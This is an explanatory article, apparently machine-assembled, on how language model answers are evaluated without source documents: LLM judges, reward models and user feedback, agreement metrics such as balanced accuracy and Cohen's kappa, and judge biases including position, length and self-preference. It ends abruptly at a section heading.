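# Evaluating language model answers without retrieved documents: LLM judges, training signals and user feedback

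## What can an answer be checked against when there are no documents?

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing from a very large amount of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT use one to answer questions, and their answers read fluently whether or not they are right. Anyone who builds or buys such a system therefore needs to evaluate its answers in order to compare two models, decide whether a new version is ready for release, stop a bad answer before a user reads it, or train the next model. Human experts still set the standard for evaluation, but they are slow and expensive, so developers automate as much of it as they can.

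An evaluator, human or automatic, has to hold the answer up against something. The easy case is the one where a source text exists.

### Checking an answer against its sources

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages from a collection and the model writes its answer from them. An evaluator can then check the answer against the same passages. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method. A language model splits the answer into short statements and decides whether the passages support each one. The score, called faithfulness, is the share of statements that are supported, so an answer with support for four of its five statements scores 0.8. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in a long-running US evaluation exercise.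 Competing systems cite documents for the sentences they write, and the evaluation compares each sentence with the document it cites. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, is stricter, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

Support from a source does not make an answer true or useful. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" is correct, but by their definition it has hallucinated because it contradicted its source. Cheng and colleagues had to add a separate check for evasive answers, since a model can get a perfect grounding score by making almost no specific claims. For example, a company's annual report fully supports the sentence "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its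 revenue", but that sentence doesn't help a user who asked what the challenges were.

Even so, the passages give the evaluator a bounded task, which is to compare the claim with the text. Without them, the evaluator has no set text to check against. Bang and colleagues describe this loss in terms of an "oracle", the authority that settles whether a statement is right. When a model answers from memory, the oracle for what it learned could be anywhere in its training data, while the oracle for factual correctness has to lie outside the model. An answer can therefore match the training data and still be wrong because the facts have changed. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo when asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held. That agrees with everything it learned but has been wrong since the summer of 2024, and an evaluator with training data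 of the same age would probably miss the error.

### Context, reference and knowledge

Papers on evaluation use the word "reference" loosely, which obscures what an evaluator can check an answer against. External context is source material that the evaluator receives and that the answer should be consistent with, such as retrieved passages or a policy document. A reference answer is an answer to the same question that is known to be correct or serves as an example of a good one. The evaluator's own knowledge is what a model learned in training or a person learned from experience.

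For news summaries, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes the context (the source article) from a reference (one acceptable summary). A sentence can be true to the article but have no counterpart in the reference, and a judge that sees only the reference has no grounds for accepting it. References work best when a question has one short answer. For a question in the FACTS tests about the boiling point of triphosgene, the grading model receives the answer 206 °C and an acceptable range of 203 to 206, so it can grade responses without knowing any chemistry or seeing a document. For an open-ended request, a handful of references cannot cover the range of good answers, as Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*.

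A language model judge still draws on its own knowledge when it has a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual protocol for grading question answering, in which the judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, with an instruction to go by the reference. The paper is about failures caused by the judge's own knowledge, which can conflict with the reference.

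The labels in the literature are not much help in telling which methods work without documents. Es and colleagues call Ragas "reference-free", but while it needs no reference answers, it does need passages. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) groups reference answers, expert-written reports and task-specific evidence together as reference information. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) counts both a judgment of fluency and a comparison with a source text as reference-free. Lan and colleagues more carefully treat context, criteria and reference answer as separate inputs, and mark whether individual methods need a reference and whether they need context.

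Evaluation is hard when the evaluator has no external context and, usually, no reference answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes an ordinary judge's verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation and C is everything else the judge receives. C may include a rubric (a written list of criteria) or worked examples, but in the hard case it contains no source material, and the judge receives nothing more before giving its verdict. A judge that searches the web first is retrieving documents, which makes it a different kind of evaluator.

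### Two examples

How much this matters depends on the question, as two invented cases show. A user who runs a website asks for a database command that deletes the accounts nobody has logged into for two years. The model replies with a friendly line of explanation and this command:

`DELETE FROM accounts;`

A user might ask for a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, to delete inactive accounts. The answer is valid SQL and runs without an error message, but it deletes every account because it leaves out a condition such as `WHERE last_login < '2024-12-05'`. An evaluator who knows basic SQL can notice this by comparing the answer with the question, without any documents.

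Another user asks how long a small lamp shop in Leeds allows for refunds, and the model answers "30 days". The shop's policy would settle the matter, but hardly anything else would. An evaluator who knows retail well can tell that 30 days is plausible, but so is 14, and an equally confident answer of "14 days" would look just as good. A larger model could not judge the answer any better unless the shop's terms were in its training data and have not changed since. Bang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model responds to a question about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse by describing it, although the shop does not exist. An evaluator can still judge the confidence of an answer. An answer of "I don't know" that refers the user to the shop's terms is better than either number, and the evaluator can recognize this without knowing the refund period.

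### The three evaluators

Without documents, three sources of judgment remain. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the question and either scores one answer (pointwise judging) or chooses between two (pairwise judging). It has broad knowledge, but Li and colleagues note that it does poorly in fields where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

A training signal is information left by training that can be used to evaluate an answer, and it comes in two forms. The first is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers how to score a new one. The second uses only the answering model, by examining the probabilities it gave to its own words, examining its internal states, or asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. These methods require different levels of access to the model. Repeated sampling works on any model that one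 can query, but Es and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not expose their word probabilities in 2023.

The remaining evaluator is the user who asked the question. Users vote on answers and rate them, and they also rephrase their questions, correct the model or edit its text.

| Evaluator | Information it uses | When it can act | What it costs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Question and answer; sometimes a rival answer or a rubric | Before release, on test questions; during use, before the user reads the answer; afterwards, on logs | At least one extra model call per verdict | Quality, and correctness as far as the judge's knowledge reaches |
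| Training signal: reward model | Question and answer; past preference labels, through its training | Before release, in training; during use, to pick among candidate answers | Many preference labels at the start, then little per answer | Quality, as the labellers saw it |
| Training signal: the model's own probabilities, internal states or repeated samples | Question and answer, plus the probabilities, the states or several answers to the same question | Before release or during use, while the model writes or just after | Little computation for probabilities, but inside access; several times the computation for repeated samples | How sure or how consistent the model is, as a stand-in for correctness |
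| User | The answer, the user's own purpose and often the result of acting on it; developers see only the reaction | After an answer has arrived, in trials or after release | No fee for most reactions; the user bears the cost of bad answers | Satisfaction, and sometimes whether the answer worked |

A human preference label costs about $1 to over $10, while a piece of AI feedback costs less than one cent, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). User reactions cost less than commissioned labels, but they have drawbacks when used to build leaderboards. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, points out that people may vote for style over correctness, and that votes come in too slowly to guide a developer who has just changed something.

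A judge that knows SQL can check the delete command without any other information. The user will have the best evidence of anyone, but only after the command has deleted the accounts. For the refund question, only the user is likely to learn the right answer, when they ask for the refund at the shop, and by then they have probably closed the chat.

Developers also train models on such verdicts, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that observes the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. It switches at random at first, but each update makes well-rewarded choices more likely, and after many updates it has a sensible rule for when to heat, called its policy. With a language model, the policy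 is the model itself, the observation is the user's prompt, the action is a complete answer, and the reward is normally one number for the whole answer. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward minus β·KL, where KL measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point and β sets how heavily that drift counts. The thermostat's reward depends on a thermometer reading, while the language model's comes from an evaluator, commonly a reward model. If the evaluator scores `DELETE FROM accounts;` highly, training will make the model produce more commands like it.

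### Counting an evaluator's errors

Suppose an expert marks 100 answers, 80 as right and 20 as wrong. A judge then accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the expert's marks.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge is correct on 84 answers out of 100, but a judge that accepts everything would be correct on 80. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is more informative. Here it is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on right answers (72/80 = 0.9) and on wrong ones (12/20 = 0.6), which gives 0.75. The judge that accepts everything gets 1 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

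*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing between judges because it determines how much of the difference between two models shows up in a judge's scores. If a share x of a model's answers is right, the judge in the table will accept a share y = 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.5x. If two models are right 60% and 80% of the time, the judge scores them at 70% and 80%, halving the difference between them. The factor of 0.5 is the judge's acceptance rate on right answers minus its false-positive rate. That factor always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.5 it is zero, and the judge would on average report no difference between any two models.

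Often nobody knows the right answers, and the best available comparison is with another rater. Raw agreement then flatters, because two raters who both accept most of what they read will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. If we treat the expert in the table as another rater, pₒ is 0.84. Both raters accept 80 answers in 100. If each had tossed a coin weighted to come up "accept" 80% of the time, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the answers, so kappa is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The weighted coin is one definition of chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists others, including a fair coin for each rater, which would give a higher kappa from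 the same counts.

Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the judge keeps its accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 but only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, kappa drops to about 0.29 while balanced accuracy stays at 0.75. Collot and colleagues criticize kappa for this, and add that agreement with another rater is the wrong target when the truth is known. When the truth is not known, agreement may be the only thing that can be measured, but it needs careful interpretation because a judge and a human annotator can both accept the lamp shop's "30 days" without having seen the policy.

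## How does an independent LLM judge score an answer, and what sways it?

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary chat model prompted to grade answers. It generates its verdict like any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability it assigns to each possible token depends on everything in the prompt, including details irrelevant to the answer's quality.

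### From the prompt to the verdict

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* divides a judgment into an instruction, the content being evaluated and a response. The instruction contains the original question, the format for the verdict, and extras such as a rubric. The response contains the verdict and often an explanation. A program then extracts the verdict from the response and stores it.

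For the delete command in the previous section, a pointwise prompt might read:

> A user asked for an SQL command that deletes the accounts nobody has logged into for two years. The assistant answered `DELETE FROM accounts;`. Decide whether the command does what the user asked and whether it could cause damage they did not ask for. Explain your reasoning in two or three sentences, then give a score from 1 (useless or harmful) to 5 (correct and safe to run).

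A competent judge will point out the missing condition and then give a score of 1. The prompt asks for the reasoning first because the model generates text in order, so reasoning written after the score could justify it but not change it.

The wording of the criteria matters just as much. If the prompt had asked only whether the answer was clear and helpful, a judge might have given it a 4, since it is short, valid and friendly. According to research reviewed in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), judges often follow their own reading of a criterion and mix up separate ones, such as fluency and relevance, even when the wording is careful. Researchers add to the problem when they compare judges with human raters who had different instructions. The human annotators of SummEval, a well-known set of rated summaries, compared summaries side by side and scored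 their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies used those ratings to test LLM judges, but some asked the judge for a score from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, and one didn't define fluency.

A pairwise prompt shows the judge a second answer:

> A user asked for an SQL command that deletes the accounts nobody has logged into for two years. Answer A is `DELETE FROM accounts;` and Answer B is `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < '2024-12-05';`. Which answer does what the user asked without causing other damage? Explain briefly, then reply with A, B or "tie".

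This task is easier because B contains a condition that A lacks, and the judge can find the flaw by comparing them. But the verdict is only relative. Suppose B had used `WHERE created_at < '2024-12-05'`, which deletes every account more than two years old, including the ones people use daily. B would still do less damage than A, so a judge could reasonably choose it, but anyone who ran B because of that verdict would lose active accounts.

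Pointwise scoring therefore suits decisions about a single answer, such as whether to block it before the user reads it. It also suits large collections, since the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of answers. Pairwise judging suits a choice between two versions of a model, particularly on qualities like tone that have no natural scale. The number of calls rises quickly with more candidates. Eight answers make 28 pairs, which take 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In some evaluations, the judge instead ranks all the answers at once, which takes one call but a long prompt.

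A rubric works with any of these formats. For the delete command, its items might be whether the SQL is valid, whether it selects accounts by last login, and whether the cut-off date is right. A developer can then see which item an answer failed. Rubrics work best when someone can list what a correct answer must contain, and how much they improve the verdicts varies a lot. In the tests on long outputs, GPT-5.2 matched experts' preferences between research reports 47% of the time without a rubric and 71% with one. On scientific surveys, a rubric raised the model's accuracy on structure from 42% to 72% but lowered its accuracy on content from 33% to 20%. A rubric didn't help most judges on creative writing, where people find it hard to say in advance what will make a story good.

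### What happened to the 80% figure

LLM judging became common after two papers in 2023. In G-Eval, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score texts against written criteria and found a high correlation with human ratings. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and compared GPT-4's pairwise choices with people's. According to the summary in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 80–85% of the pairs, while the humans agreed with each other on 81–82%. Many developers adopted LLM judges because a judge that agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other looks like a fair substitute for them.

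The 80% agreement figure has held up, but it overstates how well judges match human raters. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models from early 2026. All of them agreed with the human labels 79–85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts (A, B or tie) and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie. If so, the 80% applies only to pairs with a clear human favourite, and the judges are much worse at recognising when two answers are about equally good.

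The 80% figure is also of little help in choosing a judge. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human raters on 83% and 85% of the MT-Bench pairs, but scored 67% and 96% on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. The 80% also doesn't carry over to work that needs expert taste. In TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, models have to pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, for 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for experienced researchers.

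### Scores that change and scores that bunch

Pointwise scores can change when a judge rates the same response again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate one preferred and one rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, without a reference answer. Each judge rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets the model sometimes choose a less probable token. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating for a response 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

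The ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale. Some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, perhaps because most fluent answers look good on their own. This caused many ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher than the rejected one in 50.1% of pairs, the same in 42.5%, and lower in 7.4%. A ten-point scale cut the ties to about 27%, but some of the extra precision was noise, since the share of pairs in which the judge scored the rejected response higher rose to 11.7%.

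At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token. That makes the score nearly repeatable, but it does nothing about the ties. A better remedy is to look at the probabilities the judge assigns to all the scores it could give, and to take their average:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is a score on the scale and p(x) is the judge's probability for it. If a judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, the expected score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. If the probabilities for another answer are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, its expected score is 3.9. The most probable score for both answers is 4, so an ordinary judge at temperature zero would score them equally.

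The idea goes back to G-Eval. The sum comes out too low when a judge puts some probability on tokens that are not scores, such as the start of a sentence. If a tenth of the probability goes to such tokens, the first answer's figures become 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27, and the sum drops to 3.69 even though the relative probabilities of the scores are unchanged. Dividing the sum by the total probability of the scores, 0.9, restores the 4.1.

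Girrbach and colleagues compared the expected score with two other ways of reading the judge's internal signals. In one, the judge answers whether the response is good, and the score is its probability of "yes". The other is a probe, a small model trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activity just before it writes the score. The expected score and the "yes" probability matched or beat ordinary ten-point ratings at picking the preferred response, by up to five percentage points on average. The "yes" probability was worse at reproducing human ratings because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Probes were useful when a judge's output probabilities were poor. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, could not follow the new prompts, but a probe still recovered a usable score from it.

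These judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), which is small compared with the leading models of 2026. Outside users can't compute the expected score for most of those models, since Norman and colleagues found that the majority of providers in their study don't expose token probabilities. Asking the judge to reason first also causes a problem, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so the score can again change from run to run. The expected score also doesn't correct a judge that is confidently wrong. If the judge puts 95% of its probability on a 5 for `DELETE FROM accounts;`, the expected score will be close to 5.

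### When scores and choices contradict each other

The same judge can score answer X higher than answer Y and then choose Y when it sees the two together. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 23.3% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. This figure includes pairs where the judge gave both answers the same score and then preferred one. Rounding alone can produce this kind of conflict. The two answers above with expected scores of 4.1 and 3.9 both get a 4, yet a judge that compares them directly may well prefer the first. *TrustJudge* has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and takes the expected score. That lowered the conflicts to 14.9%, so rounding explains only part of the problem.

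Pairwise choices can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which leaves no way to rank the three. Or it may call X and Y a tie, and Y and Z a tie, but prefer X to Z. Wang and colleagues found that most contradictions were of this second kind. These are less worrying than the first kind, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

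Many of the ties were also artificial. The usual procedure asks the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* instead adds up the probabilities from the two runs. Suppose the judge gives X a probability of 0.6, Y 0.3 and a tie 0.1 when X comes first, and X 0.35, Y 0.5 and a tie 0.15 when Y comes first. The usual procedure finds one win each and records a tie. The sums are 0.95 for X, 0.8 for Y and 0.25 for a tie, so X wins. With the same Llama judge, the share of small groups of answers that contained a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, by roughly 1 to 7 percentage points depending on the model. This matters because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent too.

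### Position bias

An LLM judge comparing two answers reads them as one continuous text, so swapping them changes the input and may change the verdict. It is less clear why a particular model favors the first or second position, and most studies measure the effect without explaining it.

Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer half the time, and position bias is the distance from one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. A bias of 0.192 means the answer in one of the two positions wins about 69% of the time. The leading models tended to do better, but not always. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper relative of the best performer, had a bias of 0.125. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the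 models that have it, so the figures may differ when it is on.

An average like this can hide errors that cancel out, since a judge may favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped, counts both kinds of error. The median flip rate across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Earlier studies had reported 25–50%, so judges have improved. But some become much less stable on hard questions. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%.

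Repeating the same prompt will not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, but its test-retest reliability was 0.992, so it gave almost the same verdicts every time.

The standard remedy is to run both orders and accept a verdict only if it is the same in each. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves no verdict on pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order. These are probably the close cases, where a developer comparing two good models most needs help. Adding the probabilities, as in *TrustJudge*, gives a decision on these pairs, but only if the judge's probabilities are accessible. Pointwise scoring avoids the issue because there is no second answer, but it has the bunching described above. Running every order is impractical for longer lists (eight answers have 40,320 orders), so evaluators shuffle the answers and rely on the effect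 averaging out.

### Length bias

Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question. A judge that has learned this association may also give higher scores for length that adds nothing. In an experiment on medical answers by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, some judges still gave long responses high scores after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

Recent measurements disagree about how serious length bias is. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which is practically zero, and they suggest that evaluators no longer need to give length bias so much attention. They caution that they used one prompt and one measure. With the 2,391 pairs in their MT-Bench data, a correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 by chance alone,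 so it is odd that every judge's was below 0.011. The calculation itself may have hidden some of the effect.

A study of newer models suggests the opposite. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model wrote each one. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after controlling for which model wrote it. In simulated patient consultations, doubling the length was associated with a gain of up to three places. These associations don't show how much of the gain the longer answers deserved. The judges were instructed to score completeness, and a longer clinical answer has more room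 to be complete.

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 method by Dubois and colleagues, is the best-known remedy for length bias. It fits a statistical model of how the judge's choices depend on length, then estimates what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This removes much of the advantage of padding, but it can also remove credit that an answer earned, because the correction applies whether the extra paragraph is filler or describes a dangerous drug interaction. A rubric that names the required content addresses the cause more directly, if someone knows what that content should be.

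### Preference for the judge's own writing

Developers often use the same model, or two models from the same company, to write answers and to judge them. The judge may then favour its own work, even without recognizing it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher ratings than humans do to text with low perplexity, meaning text that the model can easily predict, which usually includes its own writing. Shared opinions could have the same effect. A model that recommends a certain drug when it writes an answer will probably agree with that recommendation when it judges one.

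Simply counting how often a judge picks its own answer proves little, because the answer may really be the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the place that a judge gave its own answer with the average place that the other seven judges gave the same answer. On average the judge placed it 1.22 places higher. The paper's win rates and rank differences together give the approximate places:

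| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other seven judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

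The differences are not directly comparable. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5 about second, so it could gain only one place by judging itself, and it gained nearly that much. At the bottom of the table, part of the effect could be noise. A judge that ranks somewhat at random moves every answer towards the middle of the list, which looks like favouritism if its own answers belong in seventh place. Noise can't explain the results for the two GPT judges, which moved their own answers away from the middle and up to the top.

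Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined the effect of uncertainty more closely. They took questions that the judge had answered worse than another model, and measured how likely it was to choose its own answer over the better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to choose that one, the cause was a failure to see the difference in quality, not self-preference. On a set of everyday requests, Qwen 2.5 7B had a 37.6% chance of choosing its own inferior answers, only 4.9 percentage points higher than for other models' inferior answers. Across reruns of four earlier studies, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The other half still matter, and in the Qwen 2.5 family the excess grew with model size, reaching 11.9 points for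 the 32B model. The judges were mostly from 2024, though, and letting them reason step by step did not clearly help.

Some judges are biased against their own answers. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. Llama 3.2 3B came out neutral because it hardly ever chose the same answer when the order was swapped, whoever had written it, so a result near zero doesn't always show that a judge is fair. These results are hard to reconcile with the medical study, in which all eight judges favoured themselves, but the two studies used different models, tasks and measures of answer quality.

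Neither study has a human verdict on who was right. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so the other seven judges may be underrating GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work and compares the results with the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard. If one of those models, acting as a judge, preferred its own output to work that did meet the standard, that preference would be an error.

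Hiding the models' names does very little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric made no real difference. Yang and colleagues had more success with a change in format. Their judges chose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

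The more common remedy is to use a judge from another company, because a different model from the same company may still be biased toward the answers it scores. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found a preference in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. A judge from another company isn't scoring its own answers, but it still favors some styles over others and may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Some evaluators average the verdicts of several unrelated judges, which reduces the effect of each judge's preferences but not of the errors they share.

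## Can a judge spot an error it does not know is one?

The lamp shop in Leeds might allow refunds for 30 days, or for 14. The user's question and the model's answer of "30 days" are the same either way, so a judge that sees only the question and answer gets the same prompt in both cases. But it should accept the answer in the first case and reject it in the second.

Suppose the judge accepts the answer with probability p. It is then right with probability p if the policy is 30 days and 1 − p if the policy is 14 days. Its balanced accuracy on this pair of cases is the mean of the two, which is 0.5 for any p, the same as random guessing. A more capable judge could have a different p, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.5.

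*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* puts the argument in general form. Let w be the material that an answer y has to respect, such as the shop's terms, and let a(y, w) record whether the answer is acceptable. Whatever the judge receives about w is h(w). The judge has enough information only if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y.

This condition means that two situations may look the same to the judge only if they deserve the same verdicts. By the data-processing inequality, a related result in information theory, processing cannot recover a distinction that the input has lost. The condition still allows h to discard almost everything. To judge the refund answer, for example, the judge needs only one line of the shop's terms.

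General knowledge helps a little. If 60% of small shops allow 30 days, a judge that accepts "30 days" will be right for 60% of them, and it can safely reject "400 years". But it will accept "30 days" just as readily for the other 40%, because it assessed only how plausible the answer is.

By contrast, a judge that knows SQL can reject the database command `DELETE FROM accounts;` using only the question and the answer. But it can't confirm that the corrected command, with `WHERE last_login < '2024-12-05'`, will work, because it can't see whether the table has a `last_login` column.

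Many questions fall between these two examples. The answer is a public fact or follows from a known rule, but the judge may not have learned it. Researchers can measure how much that matters because they can ask the judge to answer the question.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions on business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and the question asks how the lease affects its accounts for 2023. The professionals' answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. A judge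 that doesn't know this accounting rule could easily accept $3,000, because that is what the business paid in 2023.

Six models answered these questions and 40 more on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench, giving 1,200 responses. Each response had three human annotations of whether it was correct, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged all the responses. The researchers split each judge's verdicts by whether it had answered the question correctly itself. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts when the judge marked single responses as correct or incorrect.

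| Judge | No reference, questions it had answered correctly | No reference, questions it had got wrong | Human reference, questions it had answered correctly | Human reference, questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

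Without a reference answer, agreement on the questions a judge had got wrong was little better than chance. The margins of error are wide (±0.14 for GPT-4o's 0.16), but agreement dropped for all five judges, if only slightly for Yi. A correct reference raised agreement on the same questions to between 0.56 and 0.81 (last column), so the difficulty of grading these questions is unlikely to explain the drop. The judges could compare the responses well enough but lacked the correct answer.

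Giving a judge a good reference answer can help more than switching to a better judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge the same responses better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o did without one.

To save human effort, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. When GPT-4o did this to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer. On the others it fell from 0.30 to 0.16, probably because GPT-4o was now comparing the responses with a wrong answer. In a separate test of all five judges, average agreement was 0.21 with deliberately wrong references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with a human-written one. References that GPT-4o had written and a person had confirmed as correct gave 0.61, so a person doesn't have to write the reference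 from scratch. The confirmation is necessary because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

Judges tend to give incorrect answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* by running judges in three languages with and without a reference. In the most extreme cases, adding the reference flipped up to 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions. On the subset that people had annotated, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend running a judge on a sample with reference answers before relying on it without them.

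The result is similar in specialist science. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) collected 4,530 answers to 755 numerical questions about a type of solar cell. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Without the answer key, neither Qwen3-14B nor an 8B model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Both are small, and a leading model would have more knowledge of solar cells. With the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the right ones. Because most answers were wrong, even these modest error rates lead the judge to pass 0.204 × 0.834 + 0.796 × 0.103 = 25.2% of the answers, about five points too many.

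### The same judge with and without the source

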